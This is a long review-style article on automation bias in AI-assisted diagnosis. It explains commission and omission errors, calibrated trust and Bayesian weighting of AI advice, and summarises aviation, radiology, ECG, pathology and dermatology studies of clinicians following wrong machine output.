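# Automation bias in AI-assisted diagnosis, and how doctors reason about their own illnesses

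## What automation bias is and where it enters a diagnosis

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, so that the machine's errors become the user's errors. Psychologists first described it in pilots. It matters in medicine because clinicians increasingly use decision support software, which gives them a diagnosis, risk score, flag or recommendation about a patient. This software is often right and helps on the whole, but when it is wrong, a doctor who would have reached the right answer alone may accept the wrong one.

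Diagnostic software is appealing because doctors make many errors without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites estimates that diagnostic error affects about 12 million American adult outpatients a year, and that about 795,000 people in the United States die or are permanently disabled by it annually. Fifteen conditions account for more than half of that serious harm, so a program that made doctors think of those conditions at the right moment could do a great deal of good. But an accurate program doesn't automatically make the doctor using it accurate, because the doctor still has to decide when to believe it.

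### A breathless patient

Suppose a man of 68 comes to an emergency department after two days of breathlessness. To gather findings, the doctor asks about cough, chest pain and past illnesses, listens to his lungs, measures his oxygen level, and orders a chest X-ray and an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Software can already be involved at this stage. Many ECG machines print a diagnosis above the tracing, and an image program may draw a box around a suspicious patch on the X-ray. These outputs are interpretations, although they look like findings. Sánchez contrasts such software with older instruments, such as a laboratory analyser, which supply a measurement for the clinician to interpret.

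Next she lists possible causes: heart failure, pneumonia, a flare of chronic lung disease, anaemia, and a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung). The list is short partly because working memory is limited. Sánchez puts its capacity at about four items. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in prose, doesn't have this limit. If she types in the case, it can return ten causes in ranked order with reasons for each.

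Then she weighs the evidence. Fever would favour pneumonia, and a swollen calf would favour a clot. At this stage a risk score may appear on her screen, such as the man's estimated chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A score looks precise whether or not it is accurate. Sánchez reports that one sepsis model already in hospital use had an area under the curve of 0.63 when outside researchers checked it. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means the model perfectly separates patients with sepsis from those without it.

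She settles on a working diagnosis and decides on the next test. That decision matters because a test can expose an earlier mistake only if somebody orders it. If the man has a clot but she believes he has pneumonia and never orders a scan, nothing in the record will show her mistake until he gets worse.

In practice, doctors do not follow these steps in order. Experts move back and forth between quick recognition and slower checking, and an AI output can arrive at any point. An LLM's answer is unusual because it covers everything from the list of causes to the next test at once, and includes the reasoning the doctor would otherwise have done. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says this changes the doctor's role from decision-maker to reviewer of AI output. That role works if people review well and consistently, and AHRQ doubts that they always do.

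### The errors and their names

Suppose the man does have a clot, but the LLM ranks pneumonia first. The doctor starts antibiotics and orders no scan, although the man's lungs sound clear and his calf is swollen. She has made a commission error, which means she has acted on wrong advice from a machine. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease, anticipates similar errors in that specialty, such as starting HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal (fungal) infection.

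A doctor makes an omission error when she misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, an image program marks nothing on an X-ray, so the doctor assumes it is clear and passes over a small shadow that she would have noticed without the program. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* imagines a junior doctor using an AI system for chest pain in a busy emergency department. It names heavy workload, complex tasks and lack of time as conditions that make automation bias more likely, and all three are common in emergency departments.

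Commission and omission errors are single events, while over-reliance is a pattern of following wrong advice, which researchers can express as a rate. A doctor who accepts eight out of ten false pneumonia diagnoses from an AI over-relies badly. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when an LLM puts a clot at the top of its list but the doctor, weary of false alarms, sends the patient home with an inhaler.

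Calibrated trust lies between these and matches how often the advice is right for the kind of case at hand. A doctor might know from experience that her hospital's image-reading program is dependable on large collapsed lungs and poor on small shadows behind the heart. She relies on it for the collapsed lungs but checks behind the heart herself. A single accuracy figure for the whole program would not help her do this, because it averages over those differences. Sánchez describes the corresponding habit as forming one's own hypotheses before consulting the system, treating its output as one piece of evidence, and verifying any disagreement. Sánchez proposes this as good practice, not as a description of an observed type of clinician.

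A high rate of over-reliance does not by itself prove automation bias, because a doctor who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. To show that the AI caused the error, a study needs to measure unaided accuracy, which is how often clinicians are right without seeing the AI's output. Some of the best-known medical studies did not measure it.

Automation bias is easily confused with complacency, which means monitoring a system less closely, especially, as AHRQ notes, when it rarely fails. Complacency can lead to automation bias, but people also accept wrong output while looking straight at the evidence against it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) discusses experiments in which participants opened enough information to see that the automation was wrong but still made the error, an effect it calls "looking-but-not-seeing". Opening more screens would not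 have prevented these errors.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one has seen or formed, and it can happen without a machine. A referral letter that mentions pneumonia can anchor a doctor, and so can her own first guess. When an LLM's list is the first thing she reads, anchoring and automation bias both favor the answers on it, so a single case can't show which one influenced her. Automation bias can also occur without anchoring. An omission error involves no first answer to stay close to, and a doctor who settles on the correct diagnosis but drops it because a program disagrees has moved away from her anchor.

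### From the cockpit to the clinic

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research of the 1990s, when computers were taking over navigation and fault detection in airliners. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka worked with NASA on how this affected flight crews. In a 1998 study of pilots flying simulated flights with modern electronic displays, they and their colleagues defined automation bias as the errors that follow when automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut.

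Some of the clearest numbers come from a simpler experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. In it, 80 undergraduates tracked a moving target on a computer screen while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always correct. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

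Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the gauges beside the aid showed that it was wrong, and only one student followed none. Excessive trust in the aid does not explain these errors, because the aided students underestimated its reliability. They guessed that it was about 81% reliable in announcing events, when the true figure was 94%.

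They also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. They gave about eleven more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the other twelve. If those rates stayed fixed, the aid would stop improving the overall score once it failed on roughly one event in five. They would probably change, though. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* points out that highly accurate automation makes the bias more common, so users get worse at catching failures as the failures become rarer.

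In a 2010 synthesis of research on complacency and automation bias, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both affect experts as well as novices, and that instructions and training do not prevent automation bias. They described the two as overlapping results of where people direct their attention. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found the same balance in health care that Skitka's students had shown. Their 2011 systematic review, *Automation bias*, found that most studies report better overall performance with decision support, but that the new errors it introduces often go unrecognised.

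Breast screening supplied some of the early medical evidence. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marked suspicious areas of a mammogram, but the human reader was still supposed to examine the whole film. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, followed up a British trial of CAD by showing 20 film readers 60 sets of mammograms to learn what happens when the software fails. Readers who had the CAD output found fewer of the cancers it had left unmarked than readers who saw the same films without it. This comparison with unaided readers made it possible to identify the misses as omission errors. CAD also increased false alarms. At seven American facilities that adopted it between 1998 and 2002, specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the readers correctly cleared, fell from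 90.2% to 87.2%.

Those results come from an older generation of software. Sánchez summarises the much later MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 105,000 women in Swedish screening to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. The CAD studies are therefore not a sound basis for judging present mammography, but they remain good evidence about how readers behave. MASAI's favourable overall results do not show what its readers did in the cases where the AI was wrong.

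ECG machines were printing diagnoses years before modern medical AI. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) reports an experiment in which 105 residents, doctors in specialist training, each read one ECG after a short case presentation. Some copies carried a false computer statement that the heart muscle was short of blood (ischemia), and others carried no computer statement. The false statement made no significant difference to how the residents read the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others. Even among residents who read the ECG as showing ischemia, 54% of those who saw the statement recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who did not.

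Because the result comes from a single ECG, the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, it suggests that asking only for a diagnosis can miss automation bias. The wrong output appeared alongside the findings and affected participants' choice of treatment, apparently without changing how they read the findings.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a 2019 study of Swedish primary care records, examined 988 patients whose ECG machine had diagnosed one of these two rhythm disorders. The machine was wrong in 89 cases. Doctors did not correct 36 of these errors, and 12 patients received anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause bleeding, for a condition they did not have. Treating those 12 patients was a commission error, but it is harder to say whether it was automation bias, because the records don't show how the same doctors would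 have read the tracings alone.

Automated ECG readings are still often wrong. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025) found that about 39% of automatic readings were incorrect in a sample of 526 patients. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (2025), which covers 159,630 tracings, physicians changed about 30% of the automated readings. The gap between the two figures doesn't measure how many errors physicians missed, because the samples differ and a change isn't necessarily a correction. But the second figure does show that doctors routinely overrule these machines. Automation bias is a tendency, and nobody has found that doctors always accept the automated reading.

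### How many physicians use AI for diagnosis

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 U.S. physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reported that 81% use AI in their practices. According to the AMA's full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), that figure combines the 72% who named at least one use of AI in their practice with a further 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

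Diagnosis is a small part of this. Only 17% of physicians reported using AI for "assistive diagnosis", up from 12% in 2024. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, and other leading uses were various kinds of paperwork. The 17% may understate how often AI influences a diagnosis, since a doctor who asks for a summary of the guidance on breathlessness can get a new idea about the patient from it. The figure may also soon be out of date, because among physicians who thought particular AI uses relevant to their work, 45% already had AI assistance with diagnosis or expected to have it by the end of 2026. All these figures are self-reported, and they do not show how often physicians followed the AI's advice.

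The AMA also asked physicians about their use of AI outside work. About 77% used an AI system for personal purposes at least once a week, and 35% did so daily. The question covered everything from internet search to customer service chatbots, so the results don't show how many physicians had entered their own symptoms. But the man with the swollen calf could himself be a doctor, with an LLM on his phone and a firm belief about what is wrong with his lungs. The experiments described above all used a simulated flight or someone else's case, and research on doctors as patients has mostly been done separately. Do doctors reason differently when they are the patient?

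## How an AI suggestion changes a clinician's judgement

An AI's suggestion is evidence, so a doctor who ignored it altogether would be making a mistake. To judge whether a doctor's change of mind shows bias, we need to know how much the suggestion should have changed the doctor's judgement. Probability theory provides a way to calculate this, and several experiments have measured how far clinicians depart from the result.

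### How much the advice should count

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is 20 to 80, or odds of 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the advice appears in patients who have the disease, divided by how often it appears in patients who don't.

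Suppose the doctor of the breathless 68-year-old man puts his chance of a clot at 20%, and a program that scans patient records then flags a possible clot. The program flags 90% of patients who have a clot (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 20% of those who don't (a specificity of 80%). The likelihood ratio of a flag is therefore 90/20, or 4.5, which raises the odds of a clot from 0.25 to 1.125, a probability of about 53%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients like him, 200 have a clot, and the program flags 180 of them. It also flags 160 of the other 800, so 180 of the 340 flagged patients have a clot.

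The flag is a good reason to order a scan, but nearly half of such flags are false. A doctor who takes "90% sensitivity" to mean that the man has a 90% chance of a clot gives the flag far too much weight.

If the program doesn't flag him, the likelihood ratio is 10/80, and the chance of a clot falls from 20% to about 3%. It is therefore partly reasonable for a clinician to relax when no flag appears. This becomes dangerous when the patient belongs to a group in which the program misses many clots, because the likelihood ratio for that group is much closer to 1. Calibrated trust here means using the likelihood ratio for the patient's own group.

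The calculation also assumes that the program's evidence is separate from the doctor's, which is often false. Suppose her 20% estimate already accounts for the man's swollen calf, and the program's flag depends heavily on her description of that calf in her notes. Among patients with a swollen calf, the program might flag 95% of those with a clot and 60% of those without. The likelihood ratio for this man is then only about 1.6, and his probability of a clot should rise from 20% to about 28%. If the program only repeated her reading of the calf, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and her estimate should stay at 20%.

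Overlap between the evidence used by the program and the clinician can even reverse the direction in which a score should change the clinician's judgement. Suppose a program gives an X-ray a 30% chance of pneumonia, in a clinic where 10% of patients have it. Alone, that score is a reason to suspect pneumonia. But if the radiologist has already noticed a hazy patch, and the program usually gives X-rays with such patches about 60%, then 30% is a low score for this kind of X-ray and should make her less suspicious than she was.

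### Do radiologists allow for the overlap?

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI's predictions change radiologists' judgement. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients and give a probability for each abnormality. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, and others with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. They knew that the AI, a 2019 program called CheXpert, used only the X-ray. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

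The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When participants could see its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average is flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the scale. AI also improved their performance when they had been unsure themselves, but worsened it when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. Extra information should not, on average, hurt anyone who applies Bayes' rule correctly, so these losses need an explanation.

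To find one, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

odds with AI = (AI's likelihood ratio)^b × (own odds)^d

For a perfect reasoner, b and d are both 1 and the likelihood ratio allows for overlap between the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own information. The version of the model that best fitted the radiologists' judgements had b = 0.26, d = 0.88 and a likelihood ratio that ignored this overlap. The radiologists gave the AI much too little weight and treated its prediction as if it were independent of their own information.

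With these weights, the doctor who started at 20% would move to about 30% after seeing the flag. That is far below the 53% that separate evidence would justify, but it is close to the 28% that was right when she and the program relied on the same swollen calf, because the two mistakes nearly cancel out in that invented case.

The two errors, underweighting the AI and ignoring the overlap between its information and the radiologist's own, don't cancel when the second reverses the direction of the adjustment. Underweighting alone could not have made the radiologists less accurate, because even a small adjustment in the right direction improves an estimate. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of readings, ignoring the overlap pointed the radiologist in the opposite direction from a correct calculation, and in those readings the AI reduced accuracy. For example, when the AI gave a probability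 between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although a correct calculation would have lowered them.

"Automation bias" usually refers to errors that clinicians would not have made without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for giving the AI more weight than one's own judgement, and they call the opposite "automation neglect". By their definition, the typical radiologist showed neglect. But radiologists who neglect the AI on average can still show automation bias in the usual sense.

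Given this behaviour, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that either the AI alone or a radiologist alone should read most cases, and a radiologist with AI should read few. They tested a 2019 program on readers who had only a short introduction to it, so the result may not apply to newer software or to readers with long practice.

Some radiologists benefited more than others. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the same data using 15 findings, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had concentrated on two broad ones. He counted a reading as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the expert panel's. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Among radiologists who were equally accurate without AI, those whose average confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from using it. A difference of one standard deviation in this match went with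 an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, about as large as the average gain.

This makes sense under Bayes' rule, since a radiologist has to know how strong her own evidence is before she can weigh it against someone else's. But the result is a correlation, and it was not statistically significant in every subset of the data. It also does not show what effect training radiologists to judge their own accuracy better would have.

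### Averaging one's own answer with the AI's

A simpler formula describes what people do with advice, whether or not they should:

final estimate = own estimate + w × (AI's estimate − own estimate)

Here w is the weight a doctor gives the AI's advice. If she thinks a patient has a 40% chance of cancer, the AI estimates 60%, and w is 0.3, her final estimate is 40 + 0.3 × 20, or 46%. At a weight of 0 she ignores the AI, at 1 she adopts its estimate, and at a negative weight she moves away from it.

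To measure w, the weight a person gives to advice, researchers ask for an estimate, show the advice, and then ask for a second estimate. Psychologists first used this method, called the judge–advisor system, to study advice from other people on questions such as what year the Suez Canal opened. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats the size of the shift between the two estimates as a measure of trust, and a more informative one than asking people whether they trust the machine.

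Averaging two estimates with a weight between 0 and 1 always gives a result between them, while Bayes' rule can give one higher or lower than both. Suppose a disease affects 20% of patients, a doctor's examination alone would raise the chance to 50%, and an AI's analysis of a separate blood sample alone would also raise it to 50%. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, so Bayes' rule puts the combined chance at 80%, but the average is still 50%. Averaging is too cautious here, but it comes much closer to the right answer when the doctor and the AI have looked at the same picture.

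People typically move their answer only about 30% of the way toward outside advice, as Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues note in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). According to *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, they discount advice because they are confident in their first answer and have little trust in the advice. Clinicians seem to discount advice less when it comes from an algorithm. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave general practitioners vignettes of patients with possible cancer, along with a real risk calculator's output. On average, the doctors gave the calculator and their own judgement about equal weight, and the calculator's influence did not fall much when the two conflicted.

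*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) compared the influence of algorithmic and human advice. In the trial, 283 palliative-care clinicians estimated the chance that each of five patients would survive for two weeks. They then all saw the same advice, but half believed it came from an algorithm and half believed it came from another clinician. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), the average weight clinicians gave the advice was 0.44 when they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.31 when they believed it came from a colleague.

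Professional rank doesn't explain the gap. Doctors in the second group thought their adviser was a nurse, while nurses thought theirs was a doctor, and both professions gave the algorithm about 0.13 more weight. Part of the difference may have arisen because Bruun and colleagues told the algorithm group that the tool had matched the accuracy of doctors and nurses in an earlier study.

### The pathology experiment

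Rosbach and colleagues measured how far advice moved people and also how often it moved them from a right answer to a wrong one, which a weight alone does not show. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. This percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. It is hard to judge by eye, and pathologists often disagree about it.

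Each participant made estimates for 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, for the same 20 with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was a working program whose mistakes occurred naturally. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To count overturned judgements, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one type of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of the threshold without AI switched to the wrong side, matching the AI's estimate. In 29 others, an expert switched from the wrong side to the correct one, again matching the AI. So although AI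 made the estimates more accurate on average, these switches introduced slightly more threshold errors than they corrected.

The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. Bad advice could not have overturned a correct judgement in those cases. Over-reliance counts only cases with wrong advice, so its rate could be considerably higher than 7%. But no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. An expert who says 24% today might say 27% in two weeks without any help. Experiments that deliberately include wrong advice, such as Qazi's trial, measure its effect more directly.

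Rosbach and colleagues estimated that experts gave the AI's suggestion a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. The weight on the AI was 0.48 under the time pressure of a countdown and 0.41 without it. There were 19 overturned judgements in each condition, but their average error was larger with the countdown (27.8 points, against 19.4 without it). With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive. The evidence for increased reliance on the AI is stronger because it comes from all the images.

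The experts also seemed to recognise good advice. The weight was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than their first estimate had been, and 0.30 when it was further away. But a bad first estimate tends to improve on a second look even without advice, which moves it toward any AI estimate near the truth. Some of the 0.74 is therefore probably not due to the AI, and the overall figure of 0.44 has the same weakness. Rosbach and colleagues take the 0.30 as a sign that experts could not fully disregard poor advice.

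### Less search, selective reading and fluent reasons

The averaging formula describes a doctor's final judgement, but she can reach that judgement in several ways. She may average her own estimate with the AI's. She may also gather less evidence, or interpret it differently, because she has already seen the AI's answer.

The most obvious worry is that the doctor stops looking. If an LLM has put pneumonia at the top of the list, she may never examine the man's calf. Eye-tracking studies have tested this for medical images, with mixed results. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, tracked three radiologists' eyes as they read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected nodules. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists found it 1.3 seconds sooner, but then spent longer on the X-ray and looked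 at more of the lungs. All three read the X-rays with boxes first, so familiarity may have made them quicker and less thorough in the later session without boxes. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast their results with a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, in which readers using AI looked at less of the breast, focused more on suspicious areas and were more accurate.

Searching less of the image isn't always harmful if the AI directs the reader to the right place, but it can lead to missed findings when the AI doesn't. Matsumoto and colleagues included 12 X-rays that had a nodule but no box. One radiologist found eight of these nodules in the session without boxes and only two in the session with them, which looks like a series of omission errors. This radiologist was also the fastest of the three and looked at the smallest part of the lungs. The other two found slightly more of these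 nodules in the session with boxes. With only three readers and 12 X-rays, these results justify a larger study but don't support firm conclusions.

A doctor can also look at all the evidence but interpret it selectively. Once she has pneumonia in mind, crackles in the man's lungs seem to confirm it, although heart failure causes them too. A finding supports pneumonia only to the extent that it is more common in pneumonia than in the alternatives, and she can easily skip that comparison when a diagnosis is already on the screen.

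The overlap problem can also occur with LLMs. Suppose a doctor types "fever" into the case description, the LLM suggests pneumonia, and she then decides that pneumonia fits because the patient has a fever. She has counted the fever twice, once in the LLM's answer and once as a check on it. A finding that the LLM never received, such as a new blood test result, would be a much better check. The pathology experiment can't show whether its participants looked at the cells selectively, because it recorded their estimates but not which cells they looked at.

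An LLM can also explain in fluent medical prose why the man has pneumonia, and the explanation may be useful if it names a finding that the doctor can verify. But its fluency is evidence for the diagnosis only if the LLM writes less convincingly when it is wrong. If it writes equally convincingly when right and wrong, the quality of the prose has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her confidence in the diagnosis.

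There is little experimental evidence for this last route. Rosbach and colleagues showed participants example images and markings to explain the AI's estimate, and suggest that these explanations may have increased trust and therefore reliance. But they did not compare the same advice with and without explanations, and their program did not write prose.

### Why experience may not correct the error

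These problems might fade with practice if doctors learn to discount the AI after seeing it fail. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn this from outcomes, using two online experiments with 223 physicians in total.

The physicians imagined treating a rare disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", with a drug still under development. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and learned immediately whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

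The labels were false, and the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the correct rating was the difference, 50. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| Experiment and label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
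|---|---|---|---|
| First, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when treating patients, and still believed the labels after seeing 60 outcomes. In the second experiment, they also concluded that an ineffective drug worked.

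Part of the reason is that the label influenced which evidence they collected. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, far too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. The treatment decisions also made the label look true to a physician who remembered only who got better. About 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, only because more of them had received a drug that works.

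In the second experiment, about 21 patients in each group would recover whatever the physician did. But physicians gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so they saw about 16 recoveries after treatment in that group and only 8 in the other. Consistent with this, physicians who gave the useless drug more often also rated it as more effective. The ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70 in both experiments. Since 70% of treated patients recovered, this is the rating one would expect from someone who considered only the treated patients.

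Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification system can be sensible when one knows nothing else about a disease. The first experiment gives this defence some support, because a physician who treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other could easily see recovery rates differ by 14 percentage points by chance. The outcomes therefore could not firmly rule out a modest difference between the groups. The defence is much weaker for the second experiment, in which a typical physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at the same rate, a result that is hard to reconcile with average ratings of 47 and 68.

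In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable, or who had a more positive attitude to AI in general, did not follow the labels significantly more when treating patients. Skitka's students also made errors by following an automated aid, even though they underestimated its reliability. A survey of how much doctors trust AI may therefore be a poor measure of how much they rely on it.

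The experiments have limits. The disease was invented and the label was the only information about each patient, so physicians could not use medical knowledge that might have made them suspicious. The physicians were recruited through the online platform Prolific and reported their own profession. No group received the same labels from a human source, so the results don't show that AI labels are more persuasive than a colleague's. In an earlier experiment by Vinas and colleagues, members of the public made the same errors with labels that were not presented as AI-based, which suggests that much of the effect comes from labels in general.

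These physicians saw every outcome immediately, even for patients they had not treated. Learning should be harder in a hospital in at least one respect, because doctors often never hear what happened to patients they sent home.

Doctors treat AI advice differently as they gain experience with it, but not necessarily better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them so carefully. The falling rejection rate is consistent with both explanations, though it is reassuring that patient mortality did not change.

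## Experiments that gave clinicians wrong advice

Hospital records can't easily show why Goldsmith-Pinkham's radiologists came to reject fewer of the AI's flags, because nobody marks the wrong flags in advance. In experiments, researchers can instead choose cases with known answers, give clinicians wrong advice on some of them, and count how many follow it. The results are often alarming, but some are less informative than they look because the researchers never found out how the same clinicians would have done without the advice.

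### Harmful and helpful switches

To detect automation bias, a trial has to compare how often clinicians are right without advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice. A switch is harmful if a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice, and helpful if they change a wrong answer to the right one after seeing correct advice.

The harmful switching rate is the share of harmful switches among cases where the clinician was right alone and the AI was wrong. The helpful switching rate is the share of helpful switches among cases where the clinician was wrong alone and the AI was right. Neither rate includes cases where the clinician and the AI agree from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can tell from such cases whether the clinician relied on the AI.

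In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, a clinician working alone gets 800 right and 200 wrong. The AI is right in 90% of the 800 but only 60% of the 200, because cases that are hard for her tend to be hard for the AI too.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right alone (800) | 720 | 80 |
| Clinician wrong alone (200) | 120 | 80 |

Suppose a clinician gets 800 of 1,000 cases right on her own. The AI is wrong on 80 of those but right on 120 of the 200 she misses, so it gets 840 right (84%). If she accepts its wrong advice 20% of the time and its correct advice 50% of the time, she makes 16 harmful switches and 60 helpful ones, and ends with 844 correct cases (84.4%). That is 4.4 percentage points better than she does alone, but only 0.4 points better than the AI does alone. If she made every helpful switch and no harmful ones, she would get 920 right.

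Her small advantage over the AI is easily lost. If she still accepts correct advice half the time, she does worse than the AI alone once her harmful switching rate passes 25%, and worse than she would have done with no AI once it passes 75%.

A researcher who studied the same 1,000 cases without measuring the doctor's unaided accuracy could overestimate the harm from wrong advice. The doctor is right in 780 of 840 cases (93%) with correct advice and in 64 of 160 (40%) with wrong advice, a gap of 53 percentage points. But she would have got only 80 of those 160 cases right alone, so wrong advice lowered her accuracy on them by 10 points, or 16 cases. About 36 points of the gap exist because the AI fails more often on cases that are hard for her too, and another 7 because correct advice helped her in the other cases.

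Researchers can remove the 36 points by planting errors at random instead of using the AI's own. This doesn't remove the 7 points, because for that they need to know how the clinician performs without advice.

To find out what clinicians would have decided without advice, researchers can ask for an answer before showing the advice, have clinicians read the same cases twice some weeks apart, or withhold the advice from a few cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports a trial that withheld it. The 228 physicians each chose treatments for four to six difficult sepsis vignettes and saw an AI's advice on all but one, picked at random. On that one, they made the best choice only 47.1% of the time (106 of 225 decisions). In cases this hard, a physician who makes a bad decision after following bad advice might well have made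 one without it.

### A full count from dermatology

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted how often physicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one and from a right answer to a wrong one. They gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an LLM-based system that searches medical texts and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. CORA's errors were genuine mistakes by the system, not planted ones, and the invitation to the study did not mention that some of its answers were wrong.

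The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They changed a wrong answer to a right one 110 times and a right answer to a wrong one 23 times. They took correct advice in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong and CORA was right (64.3%), and abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong (35.4%).

That leaves six harmful switches unexplained. The counts imply that in those six cases the physician gave up a right answer that CORA had also given. These switches may be ordinary inconsistency, which could also explain some of the reversals in the pathology experiment.

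CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians' final answers were wrong in 61 of them. In 44 of those 61, the physicians had also been wrong before they saw CORA's answer, which an analysis without their first answers would have missed.

By the same calculation, CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher by copying it every time. They lost far more by rejecting correct advice (61 cases) than by accepting wrong advice (17).

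Chanda and colleagues do not regard this pattern as automation bias, because physicians who deferred indiscriminately would have resisted almost no wrong advice. Their standard is more demanding than the usual definition, which counts any case where a physician drops a right answer for a machine's wrong one, even if the physician responds sensibly in other cases.

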